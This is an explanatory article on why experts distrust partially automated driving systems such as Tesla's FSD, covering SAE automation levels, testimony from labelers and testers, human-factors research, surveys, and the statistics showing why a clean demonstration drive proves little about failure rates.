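# Expert trust in partially automated driving: why a good demonstration is not proof of reliability

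## What is partial driving automation, and what must the driver still do?

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver supervises and stays responsible. The simplest systems keep a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the traffic ahead on a motorway. The most capable, of which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best known, can take a car from a driveway to a parking space across town without the driver touching the controls.

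Many people who build, test or study partially automated driving systems would not rely on them, even after watching them complete whole trips without a mistake. Their position is easier to understand if you know which parts of driving the car handles and which the driver must still do.

### The levels of automation

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, published the commonly used levels of driving automation in 2014. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have since adopted them, according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body for carmakers. The driving task, as the Alliance describes it, includes steering, braking and accelerating, monitoring the car and the road, and deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal. The levels depend as much on the monitoring and decisions as on the steering, braking and accelerating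 that people tend to think of when they picture a car driving itself.

The table condenses the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Who must respond if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Driver | Driver | Blind-spot warning |
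| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver | Tesla FSD, GM Super Cruise |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system requests it | Mercedes-Benz's eyes-off system |
| 4 (driverless operation) | Does all the driving in limited conditions | System | System | Waymo's robotaxis |
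| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | System | System | None in service |

The job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer well for an hour, but its classification doesn't guarantee that it will detect its own mistakes, so the driver has to notice them without a prompt. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public-education campaign, tells drivers that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. The same page notes that levels describe features rather than cars. One car can run at Level 1 on a country road and at Level 2 on the motorway ten minutes later.

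At Level 3 the driver may look away but must stay awake and available to take the wheel when the system requests it. At Level 4 the driver no longer has this duty. The original summary table, SAE International's *Automated driving* (2014), required a Level 4 system to cope when a person fails to respond properly to such a request, so a Level 4 car can drive with no one inside.

The SAE levels are technical descriptions, and liability for a crash depends on local law. Still, the law tends to follow the division of work between driver and car. At Level 2 the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains for California, where texting remains illegal while the software drives. A court may also hold the manufacturer partly to blame. Responsibility is less clear at Level 3. Some industry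 executives have warned that passing control back and forth between car and driver raises complicated questions of safety and liability, according to *Ποια μάρκα μετατρέπει τα αυτοκίνητα σε «ρομπότ»* in the Greek magazine 4troxoi, which drew on Reuters. At Level 4 no driver has a duty to take over, so attention naturally turns to the company that built or runs the car.

### How a Level 2 system drives

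A basic partial driving automation system combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control uses a radar or camera to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, then controls the accelerator and brakes to keep the gap the driver chose. Lane centering uses a camera to find the lane markings and makes small steering corrections to keep the car between them. Each is a Level 1 feature by itself, and the two running together make Level 2. Most newer vehicles have both, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. A basic system follows a lane but not a route, and leaves junctions to the driver.

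General Motors' Super Cruise adds a stored map to cameras, radar and satellite positioning. GM made the map by surveying roads with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so the car has data on the next bend before its cameras reach it. When the system is active, a green light bar shows on the steering wheel and the driver can let go, according to InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM's Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*. The feature is unavailable on roads outside the map.

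Tesla's FSD instead relies on cameras (nine of them on a recent Model Y, by TechSpot's count) and an end-to-end network, a single trained neural network that turns camera images into driving instead of using separate hand-written rules for each situation. Version 15, which Tesla began sending to its first customers on 21 November 2026, extends this approach. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a vision component trained on millions of internet videos and navigation that learns from the routes Tesla's fleet tends to take. This kind of training lets a system handle streets that nobody surveyed in advance. It also means that people have to measure how the car responds to something like a ladder lying in the road, because they can't find out by reading the program.

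Every system is designed for certain *operating conditions*, such as roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. According to SAE International's one-page chart (2021), Level 3 and 4 features will not operate unless all required conditions are met. Level 2 products vary in how much they enforce their limits. Super Cruise enforces its most important limit by engaging only on its mapped roads. FSD will operate on almost any street, and the driver must do much of the work of recognising when conditions have become too hard for it. According to the v15 release notes, the software is better at detecting road debris, chains, potholes and small animals, and at avoiding deep standing water. An owner can learn from this list where the earlier software was weaker, but not how often the new software still misses a chain on the road.

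Frequent software updates also make the driver's job harder. 4troxoi noted that Tesla, Rivian and many Chinese manufacturers are ahead of traditional carmakers in sending updates to cars over the air. A driver who has spent a year learning where one version goes wrong may then have to use a new version that behaves differently.

### Hands-on, hands-free and eyes-off

Carmakers market these systems by what they let the driver stop doing. A hands-on system requires the driver to hold the wheel. Early versions of FSD, for example, required a periodic tug on the wheel and issued escalating warnings if the driver didn't give one. A hands-free system usually monitors the driver's face with a camera instead. Both are Level 2, and the driver must watch the road in both, but a driver whose hands are in their lap is further from the controls when something goes wrong.

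An eyes-off system belongs to Level 3 or above. In AP's *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, Tyson Becker, who runs autonomous-vehicle strategy at GM, said that drivers using today's Super Cruise may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. With the system GM is developing, he said, they could look at a laptop, take a meeting or watch a film.

Few cars have an eyes-off system yet, though Mercedes-Benz and a handful of other makers have introduced one. 4troxoi reported that such systems usually work only in small areas and at low speeds, such as in stop-and-go traffic. GM plans to launch eyes-off motorway driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric luxury SUV. It has since said that it will extend the feature to its big pickups and SUVs, which Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) identified as its best-selling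 and most profitable vehicles. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told AP that a whole group of companies is aiming for 2028. Carmakers have a commercial reason to offer eyes-off driving, because drivers will pay more for a feature that gives them time back, and a system they must supervise gives back very little.

### What is on sale in late 2026

FSD is the most ambitious supervised system on general sale in the United States, but its name implies more automation than its classification allows. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". American customers pay $99 a month. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), from the Malaysian motoring site Paul Tan, put the number of markets at around 20, including Canada, Mexico, China, Australia and South Korea. Tesla's own list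 in October had 17 entries, ten of them European, and did not include China, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. European approval began with the Netherlands in April, and Tesla agreed to sell the system there as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. France had not authorised FSD by October, and Malaysian owners who paid for the option still cannot switch it on.

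Super Cruise has a narrower purpose and a longer record, having been on sale since 2017. GM now fits it to more than 20 models, and about 750,000 vehicles in North America have it. AP puts its road network at over 630,000 "roads" in the United States and Canada, presumably meaning miles, while SlashGear's *Every GM Model That Offers Hands-Free Towing In 2026* gives more than 750,000 miles of scanned road. GM also offers the system in China and South Korea. In mid-December it will reach Europe on three electric Cadillacs, covering 111,000 miles of road in 16 countries at up to 130 km/h. The European version changes lanes only after the driver indicates, whereas the US version can do so unprompted unless the car is towing a trailer.

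Ford's BlueCruise resembles Super Cruise and allows hands-free driving on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved. Rivian, the American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, also sells hands-free driving. In China, Huawei, XPeng and several competitors offer Level 2 systems that follow a navigation route through city streets, so they are more like FSD than the American motorway products. All of these systems leave the driver in charge. IIHS, the research institute funded by American car insurers, classes partial automation as a convenience feature.

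Rob Stumpf reported in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. The company said that 75% of its new cars in North America were delivered with one, up from 55% a quarter earlier. However, more than half of the "subscribers" in the previous quarter's count had bought the software outright. New Teslas also now come with only adaptive cruise control, as Stumpf noted in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers*. Buyers who want lane centering have to take FSD, so some of the 75% may want nothing more than lane centering.

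Mileage is better evidence of use. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reports in *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* that Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion supervised miles in late November, about 40% of them in cities, and that the latest billion took a little over three weeks. Spread over 1.74 million cars, that latest billion comes to roughly 25 miles per car per day. This estimate is crude because it ignores free trials and any growth in subscriptions since September, but it suggests that FSD does much of the everyday driving for many owners. By comparison, GM's customers have driven a little over a billion hands-free miles in nine years.

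Many drivers do not use Level 2 features heavily. The AAA Foundation cites several studies, published between 2020 and 2025, in which drivers often switched the features off or stopped using them altogether.

### What a good drive demonstrates

An *intervention* is any moment when the driver takes over from the system or corrects it, whether or not a crash was likely. A *critical error* is a system error that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected it. After the v15 release, two owners reported that their cars had tried to park in a disabled bay. Stopping the car from doing so is an intervention, but the error is not critical because it is unlikely to cause a crash. If the car fails to detect a cyclist and the driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, the failure is a critical error and the braking is an intervention. If the driver is looking elsewhere, a critical error can occur without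 an intervention, and the car either crashes or avoids a crash by luck.

The number of interventions is therefore a rough guide to the number of critical errors, and the count of critical errors depends heavily on who decides which interventions were critical. Tesla claims that v15 improved its "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, but it has not explained which interventions it treats as critical or what baseline it used.

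*Demonstrated capability* is what a system has done on particular observed drives. In the summer of 2026 Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver who estimates that he uses FSD about 95% of the time, took his Model Y across San Francisco. The car drove through neighbourhood streets, passed a construction zone on Geary Boulevard, climbed Twin Peaks and parked at the top. Few cars on sale ten years ago could have done any of this. *Reliable capability*, by contrast, is what a system does at a known, low failure rate across all its operating conditions.

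Suppose, for illustration, that the car makes one critical error in every thousand trips like Hashimi's. A passenger who rides along once has a 999 in 1,000 chance of seeing no such error. An owner who makes two trips a day will wait more than a year, on average, to encounter one, and may well have stopped watching for it by then. A million such cars making two trips a day will make 2,000 critical errors daily. The passenger's report of a trip without errors can be accurate even though the same software makes all of these errors.

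Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, made much the same point when promoting v15. He wrote that it is 25 times safer than v14 across the fleet, but that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive and appears only over millions of miles. If he is right, a passenger would struggle to tell from one test ride which version is safer.

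## Which experts distrust these systems, and how much weight do their judgements bear?

One owner drives too few miles to learn how often FSD makes a rare mistake. Other people have a wider view. Some of Tesla's office staff watch video from many customers' cars, test drivers supervise the software for whole shifts, and statisticians compare crash counts across large fleets. Some people in these groups say they would not rely on the system. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree, because surveys of experts have mostly asked about driverless cars or automation in general. The evidence for expert distrust of Level 2 systems comes from interviews, a lawsuit, one engineer's account of his own crash and long-running research on how people supervise machines.

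*Trust* here means a person's expectation that the system will do its job when a failure could harm them. *Reliance* is how the person acts on that expectation, such as by switching the system on or looking away from the road. A person can use a system without trusting it much, as when an owner turns on FSD every day but never takes her eyes off the traffic.

### What each kind of expert can see

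The word "expert" covers people with very different jobs. Human-factors researchers, in the last row of the table, study how people work with machines.

| Expert | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The software's design, test results and sometimes data from the whole fleet | How an ordinary owner will behave after months of use |
| Data labeler | Video of failures from many cars | The uneventful miles between the failures |
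| Professional tester | Whole drives, including the dull parts | Very rare failures, unless many testers pool their miles |
| Crash statistician | Crash counts for large numbers of cars | Near misses, and any data the manufacturer keeps private |
| Human-factors researcher | How people supervise automation | How often a particular car's software fails |

Tesla could combine most of these views, since its cars record video, mileage and what the driver was doing. It publishes headline figures but keeps the underlying crash data secret, according to a May 2026 Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management. Outside statisticians therefore have to work with the headline figures. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said the result amounted to misleading marketing.

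That is a judgement on Tesla's evidence, and a company can argue badly for a safe car. Marco Benedetti, a former federal crash statistician who reworked the comparison for Reuters, warned against treating even his corrected figure as a measure of how safe FSD is. The statisticians' complaint is a reason to withhold trust, but it isn't a measure of how often the car goes wrong.

### The labelers' testimony

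Data labelers watch video from cars and mark what it contains so that engineers can train the software on it. They also report serious problems to the engineers. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labelers and one former Tesla self-driving engineer. Seven of the labelers wouldn't trust the software with their own journeys, and one explained that they had all watched it fail. Another would turn down a ride in one of Tesla's robotaxis even if somebody paid him.

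The reasons the former employees gave included cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles or give motorcyclists enough room. Some had watched cars fail to brake on motorway off-ramps, and in one clip the car hit a concrete wall. Two had seen FSD fail to avoid construction zones, and one of them recalled a car nearly hitting the workers. Three described cars hitting animals at speed without braking. Two had seen drivers take over at the last second because the software had not recognised a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and two others remembered cars nearly hitting children. Five said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers treated as a low priority. One labeler reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

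Most of these would count as critical errors, and several are errors a passenger on a test ride would be very unlikely to see.

Reuters did not review the videos, so the details depend on the labelers' memories. But some of the accounts overlap, and federal regulators were separately concerned. When Reuters published, the US road-safety agency NHTSA was investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD had run red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and at least nine incidents in which fog, glare or something similar had reduced visibility. Failures of this general kind almost certainly happen, but the labelers were badly placed to know how often.

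Another reason for caution is that all nine had left the company. Five described a disjointed workplace with monotonous work, generally low pay and high turnover, and people who leave such a job may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But current employees risk their jobs by talking, so an investigation like this one will always rely on people who have left.

Nine is also a small number compared with Tesla's Utah labeling staff, which had grown to about 300 by the time the company's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025. Reuters did not describe the nine as representative or report what the other two thought about riding with FSD. Its reporting establishes that at least seven well-placed people distrust the system, but not that 78% of Tesla's labelers do.

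The labelers were describing software from early 2026 and before. Tesla released version 15 in November and claims a large improvement. The labelers' testimony can't confirm or refute that claim, but it does identify situations in which to test the new version, especially around school buses, crosswalks and construction zones.

### One error rate from two vantage points

A labeler and an owner can form opposite impressions of the same software without either being careless. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes one critical error per million miles, and that a million cars each drive 30 miles a day with the system on. The fleet covers 30 million miles and makes 30 critical errors a day. A single driver would wait about 91 years on average to meet one, because that is how long she would take to drive a million miles. After ten years of daily use, she would still have about a 90% chance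 of never having seen one.

The imaginary fleet's error rate is invented, but its size is realistic. Tesla's public counter implies that its customers now drive more than 40 million miles a day on FSD.

Suppose the company sends every one of those errors to a team of ten labelers, so that each labeler watches about 1,100 near misses or crashes a year. Based on what they have each seen, the driver tells her friends that the car has never made a mistake, and the labeler tells his never to get in.

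The driver's experience is too short to reveal a rare failure, while the labeler sees many problems but no count of the miles that went well. If the software became ten times safer while the fleet grew tenfold, his team would still receive 30 clips a day, and he might reasonably conclude that nothing had improved. If the company asked for more clips of one problem, he might think that the problem was getting worse. Tesla's labelers worked under shifting priorities like these. Four of them told Reuters that managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut FSD down.

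Tesla managers controlled who could see which clips. An informal "trauma team" in Palo Alto handled footage of near misses with pedestrians, and labelers elsewhere saw it only when some slipped through. So although an ordinary labeler saw far more failures than a typical owner would, they may not have seen the worst ones.

Two large screens in the Utah office displayed the distance FSD was covering between interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market" and did not improve consistently. Such a figure is more informative than any clip because it relates failures to miles driven. But the account is one person's recollection, without numbers, and drivers intervene for many harmless reasons.

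Whether to rely on a supervised system depends on how often drivers catch its errors as well as how often it makes them. In the illustration, the fleet has about two crashes a week if drivers catch 99 of every 100 critical errors, but three a day if they catch only 90. The labelers had evidence about the software's mistakes but much less to say about how well drivers in general catch them.

### Professional testers

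A test driver sits through whole drives and sees the system perform both well and badly. In principle, this makes a tester's judgement more balanced than a labeler's. But very little of what Tesla's testers think is public, and the most prominent recent account comes from a lawsuit.

Javier Medrano oversaw FSD testing in Houston until Tesla fired him. His lawsuit alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" in the testing (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). It also accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*).

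These claims come from a dismissed manager who is suing his former employer, so they warrant caution. They also concern the people and procedures around the car more than how often the software fails. If operators really were overstretched, the tests put the public at greater risk, because a tired or distracted operator is less likely to catch an error. The test results would also be less trustworthy, since an operator who misses a harmless error may never record it.

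### A self-driving engineer's own crash

Raffi Krikorian, now Mozilla's chief technology officer, used to run Uber's self-driving car division. He led the team that built the vehicles and trained its safety drivers on when and how to take over. Few people could have been better prepared to supervise FSD, and he used it regularly until it crashed with him at the wheel.

Krikorian described the accident and what he took from it in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), an essay in The Atlantic. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* gives a fuller summary. Krikorian was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, on a route he had driven hundreds of times. His Model X was on FSD, and his hands were on the wheel. As the car entered a turn, the wheel jerked erratically and the car slowed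 without warning. He grabbed the wheel but could not recover in time, and the car hit a concrete wall. The crash wrecked the car and left him with a concussion, but his children were unharmed.

He had come to rely on FSD gradually. At first he used it only on highways, where lane markings are clear and traffic is predictable. Then he tried it on a local road, and it worked well enough that using it became a habit.

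Krikorian objects mainly to the job the system gives the driver. He argues that an unreliable machine keeps people alert and a perfect one needs no supervision, but a nearly perfect one leads them to stop paying attention. TechRadar's *'That’s where the danger lies'* quotes him on "asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless". He also objects that the driver gets the blame, as the insurance report carried his name rather than Tesla's. In a passage of the essay that Readwise reproduces, he borrows a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the human user of a failed automated system its "moral crumple zone". The phrase likens a person who absorbs the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though that part is there to protect the people inside.

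This case is evidence from a single crash, and the description of what the car did is Krikorian's own. As the driver of a car that hit a wall, he has an obvious reason to favour an explanation that spreads the responsibility. Electrek, which publicised his essay, openly campaigns against the way Tesla sells FSD. Krikorian once led a competing programme, although his current job does not involve selling a rival car.

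Krikorian's case is still evidence against a common defence of Level 2 systems, that crashes happen to people who don't understand the technology. He understood it about as well as anyone can. By his account, he wasn't breaking the rules, and he did react. One case can't show how often expert supervision fails, but it does show that expertise doesn't always prevent a crash.

His record at Uber also calls for some care. He notes that the early pilot programmes had no injuries in the two years he ran the division. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An injury-free pilot is a bigger sample than one flawless trip, but it can also make a system look more reliable than it is.

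### What human-factors researchers said before these cars went on sale

Human-factors researchers were familiar with Krikorian's argument long before his crash. In April and May 2015, months before Tesla released its Autopilot feature, twelve of them gave interviews about automated driving. Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues published the results in *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (2017). Each interview followed a 35-item questionnaire and lasted 45 to 90 minutes.

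Marieke Martens, a professor at the University of Twente, said "I do not believe in SAE Level 2" and argued that drivers can't pay attention to both the road and the automation for long periods. She thought Level 2 was suitable for tests by expert drivers or technicians, but said the versions on sale would work well only if they were already reliable enough for Level 3. Karel Brookhuis of the University of Groningen said that people are notoriously bad at spotting occasional mishaps. Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton thought automated vehicles were worthwhile only if drivers neither had to supervise them nor were liable for them. Jan Andersson, of Sweden's road research institute, asked who would want to use a system they can't fully control but are always liable for.

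The twelve experts had an average of 19 years in the field, but they were not an independent sample. Nine belonged to the same European research project. All twelve co-wrote the paper, and they revised and finalised their own statements. The result is closer to a joint position paper than to a survey, so agreement among the twelve shouldn't count as twelve separate findings.

These experts' forecasts about technology have a mixed record. Maxime Flament, who worked for a European intelligent-transport organisation, thought that Level 3 cars might never reach the market, but Mercedes-Benz has since sold a Level 3 model. Brookhuis expected automated vehicles within ten years, but only on segregated routes. By May 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were operating on ordinary streets in 11 American metropolitan areas. Kyriakidis and colleagues had already noted in their paper that Tesla's Autopilot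 showed that even experts in the field may underestimate how fast some companies move.

These researchers studied human attention, so a poor forecast about engineering doesn't refute their claim about it. The claim does need new evidence, because the cars of 2015 lacked much of the technology that now checks whether the driver is watching. A 1951 report had already warned that people are poor monitors of complex machines. Kyriakidis and colleagues asked whether repeating that message for decades meant their own field had made little progress, or had played a consistent and necessary role in warning others.

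Not all of these researchers distrusted automation itself. Andersson thought that going straight to full automation would bring the greatest benefits, because it would avoid most of the problems of shared control. Several others saw a future for vehicles that do all the driving on limited routes. It is therefore consistent for an expert to trust a robotaxi but refuse to rely on a Level 2 car, because the objection is to having a bored person supervise a capable machine. The labeler who wouldn't ride in a Tesla robotaxi objected to the software itself. The two groups agree about using FSD, but for different reasons, so their judgements can't simply be added together as support for the same claim.

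### What surveys of experts and the public have found

Experts in larger surveys are more optimistic, partly because they were asked different questions. In *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, Rezaei and Caulfield (2021), of Trinity College Dublin, analysed a 2019 online questionnaire completed by 185 transport professionals. It asked about Level 5 cars, which drive themselves everywhere. Of the respondents, 64.8% expected such cars to reduce accidents moderately or substantially, while 19.8% expected accidents to rise. Yet 57.2% also called for much more investigation and preparation before the cars went on public roads.

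The biggest technical worry, with 47.1% of the answers, was that a car might misunderstand the people, animals and objects around it. Sensor failure and system shutdown drew 34.5%. Respondents also split over whether a fully automated car should keep its steering wheel and some manual controls, with about 52% in favour and 45% preferring a car without a wheel.

These figures are less precise than they look. Rezaei and Caulfield recruited mainly through transport groups on LinkedIn and acknowledged that not all respondents were experts in automated vehicles. Some of the percentages are also shares of answers rather than of people, because respondents could choose more than one technical concern. The respondents who regarded safety as a significant concern made up about 46% of the sample but gave nearly 55% of the answers. The 64.8% figure for fewer accidents is therefore a share of answers,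 and the share of professionals who expected fewer accidents may be somewhat different.

In a smaller Australian study, *A comparison of the views of experts and the public*, Swain, Truelove and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 experts and held eight focus groups with 34 members of the public. Most people in both groups were enthusiastic about automated vehicles, but a minority in each were sceptical. Their worries included the difficulty of monitoring the system and the loss of driving skills. The experts came from fields as different as optometry and computer science, so the study shows the range of informed opinion better than it shows how common each opinion is.

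Newer surveys have not filled the gap. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) collected the views of 90 experts, but on how automated cars should behave around other road users. Its sample also shows how much an average can depend on who counts as an expert. Thirty-five respondents were developing automated vehicles, eight were testing them, three were qualified safety or test drivers, and one was researching human factors. If the survey had asked about Level 2, human factors researchers, whose profession has objected to it the longest, would barely have affected the result.

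In the consultancy McKinsey's *Where to next?*, 49% of the experts surveyed expected that by 2035 the mass market for private cars would centre on "L2+", an industry term for the more capable Level 2 systems. In the firm's 2023 survey, 52% had expected the market to move towards Level 3 or higher. The change suggests that specialists now think eyes-off driving will take longer to become ordinary. It doesn't show whether they trust Level 2 cars, since people can expect a product to sell well without trusting it.

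The public favours Level 2 more clearly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked a nationally representative sample of Americans similar questions each year since 2019, and 1,992 people responded in 2025. Respondents first watch a short video about the levels, and the analysis includes only licensed drivers who say they understand them at least somewhat. Of Levels 2 to 5, drivers trusted Level 2 the most to reduce the likelihood of a crash. That trust rose between 2019 and 2025, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

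Among people who answered in both 2019–20 and 2024–25, 57% of those who had first preferred a Level 4 car later chose a lower level. This group of 316 drivers was not representative of the country, but the shift fits the wider trend. S&P Global (2025) found a similar preference for Level 2 and Level 2+ systems over Level 3 among nearly 8,000 people in eight countries. Auto Service World's *Trust is up but fear persists for self driving vehicles* reports that only 13% of American drivers in an AAA survey said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier.

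The public tends to trust Level 2 more than driverless cars, while the human-factors researchers of 2015 saw Level 2 as a particular problem. Part of the disagreement comes from what people think they are trusting. The AAA Foundation defines Level 2 as automation in which the driver is expected to be in control at all times. A respondent who trusts such a car is also trusting herself to catch its mistakes, and most people think they drive well. Human-factors researchers see the driver's attention as the weak part of the arrangement.

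Many drivers share the researchers' main worry, that people will rely too much on Level 2 technology. In 2025, 44% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about this, and 47% were as concerned that the technology might malfunction.

### Informed people who do rely on them

Some people who know these systems well use them every day. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver whose Model Y took him across San Francisco, has seen the software handle far more trips than a reviewer would. He can't establish the rate of very rare errors from his experience, but he has learned a good deal about the common ones, such as where the car hesitates or picks the wrong lane, which is useful for a driver who intends to keep watching.

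Chuck Cook, an airline pilot in Florida, tested an early version of FSD on city streets. Marquette Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla’s New “Full Self Driving” Technology* (2022) discussed a day that New York Times journalists spent riding with him. His car chose a route, recognised other vehicles and reacted to them, yet the law school's writer found the results disturbing. A pilot may well be more at ease with such a system than a lawyer, because pilots supervise automation as part of their job. But pilots also have extensive training and usually a copilot, and Tesla does not supply either with its cars.

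Another owner, named Key, kept relying on Tesla's software after a crash that destroyed his Model S. According to a journalist's account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he was reassured to learn that the software had long had trouble telling stationary objects from the background, because this meant the crash had a known cause. He bought three more Teslas and paid extra for FSD, which was still in beta and cost $15,000 at the time.

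Key's reasoning has merit, because a driver who knows that a system misses stationary objects can watch for them, and predictable failures are easier to guard against than random ones. But that knowledge helps only while the driver is paying attention, and only until an update changes the car's behaviour. Modern end-to-end software may also fail in ways that nobody can describe so simply.

The best-informed advocates of FSD work at Tesla. They have the fleet-wide data that labelers, owners and outside statisticians lack, so their confidence would carry great weight if they published enough for others to check it. They also have a financial interest in promoting the product. In November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that the company almost felt comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and that it would look closely at the safety statistics in the next month or two. Six months later,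 Reuters noted that Tesla had still not allowed it. Legal caution may explain some of the delay, but Tesla, which has the most data, was still telling its customers to watch the road.

People can have good reasons to use a system that they wouldn't trust to drive alone. It may relieve them of tedious work, and they may switch it off whenever traffic gets complicated, as research cited by Reuters suggests many drivers do. An owner who uses FSD this way and a labeler who refuses to ride with it could agree about how often it fails but differ over whether the owner will be watching when it does. Krikorian also used FSD only on the highway at first, then dropped that limit because it had done well on local roads.

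## Why does a flawless drive say so little about reliability?

A Tesla running FSD recently drove for about 21 minutes in the old centre of Aarhus, Denmark, without its driver having to touch the wheel or the pedals. It waited for cyclists, steered around parked prams and slowed for pedestrians. Motor24's *Tesla testa condução autónoma supervisionada nas ruas mais estreitas da Dinamarca* noted two minor lapses in the video: the car moved out around an obstacle without signalling, and it stopped too far back from the line at a traffic light. A viewer can fairly conclude that the software can drive through crowded, cobbled streets. But 21 minutes can't show how often it would fail there, because measuring a low failure rate takes a lot of driving.

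### The chance of a clean run

Suppose a system makes critical errors at a constant average rate of r per mile, and that an error on one mile doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The chance of driving one mile without an error is 1 − r. For two miles it is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and for m miles it is (1 − r)^m. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(−rm), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rm. Here rm is the average number of errors over the m miles.

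A system that makes one critical error per 1,000 miles has an rm of 0.02 on a 20-mile demonstration, which gives it a 98% chance of finishing without an error. If its owner drives 900 miles in a month, rm is 0.9 and the chance of an error-free month is 41%. At that mileage, the car would crash about 11 times a year if nobody corrected its errors. A system with ten times the error rate would still complete the 20-mile demonstration without an error 82% of the time.

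The same formula shows which error rates a clean run rules out. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. At the borderline rate, exp(−rm) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rm ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/m. By this *rule of three*, after m miles without an error, you can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below three errors per m miles.

| Distance without a critical error | Chance of this if the true rate is one per 1,000 miles | Rates it rules out at 95% confidence |
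|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 98% | Worse than one per 7 miles |
| 100 miles | 90% | Worse than one per 33 miles |
| 900 miles | 41% | Worse than one per 300 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 37% | Worse than one per 330 miles |
| 10,000 miles | Less than 0.01% | Worse than one per 3,300 miles |

A failure-free 1,000-mile test rules out only error rates worse than about one per 330 miles. It can't show whether the car makes an error every 500 miles or every million miles.

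### How RAND reached 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. They asked how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse. The answer is 275 million miles, which is 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

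The required distance depends on the death rate, which changes from year to year. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles it is 250 million miles, and at 1.0 it is 300 million. A single death during the test would have a larger effect, raising the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million by the formula that Kalra and Paddock give for imperfect cars.

These distances only set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Less serious events are easier to measure. Americans had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car does no worse than that.

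Tesla's own European tests fall a little short of that distance. The company says its engineering cars drove 1.6 million km, about a million miles, without causing a crash (ecomento, *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026). By the rule of three, this excludes rates worse than one crash per 330,000 miles. The American average in the RAND figures was one reported crash per 530,000 miles. The comparison is rough, since Tesla counted only the crashes its cars caused and the American figure covers all reported crashes. Still, a million miles without a crash would not quite establish that a car is as good as an average driver.

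Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. Tesla has since sold its supervised system, FSD, to customers, who drive more than 40 million miles a day with it. At that rate, they cover RAND's 275 million miles in a week and its 8.8 billion in about seven months. Distance is no longer the main obstacle for Tesla, but these miles measure something different from what RAND considered, because a person was supervising throughout. The crashes show how often the car and driver fail together, but drivers correct many of the software's own errors, which then never appear in crash reports.

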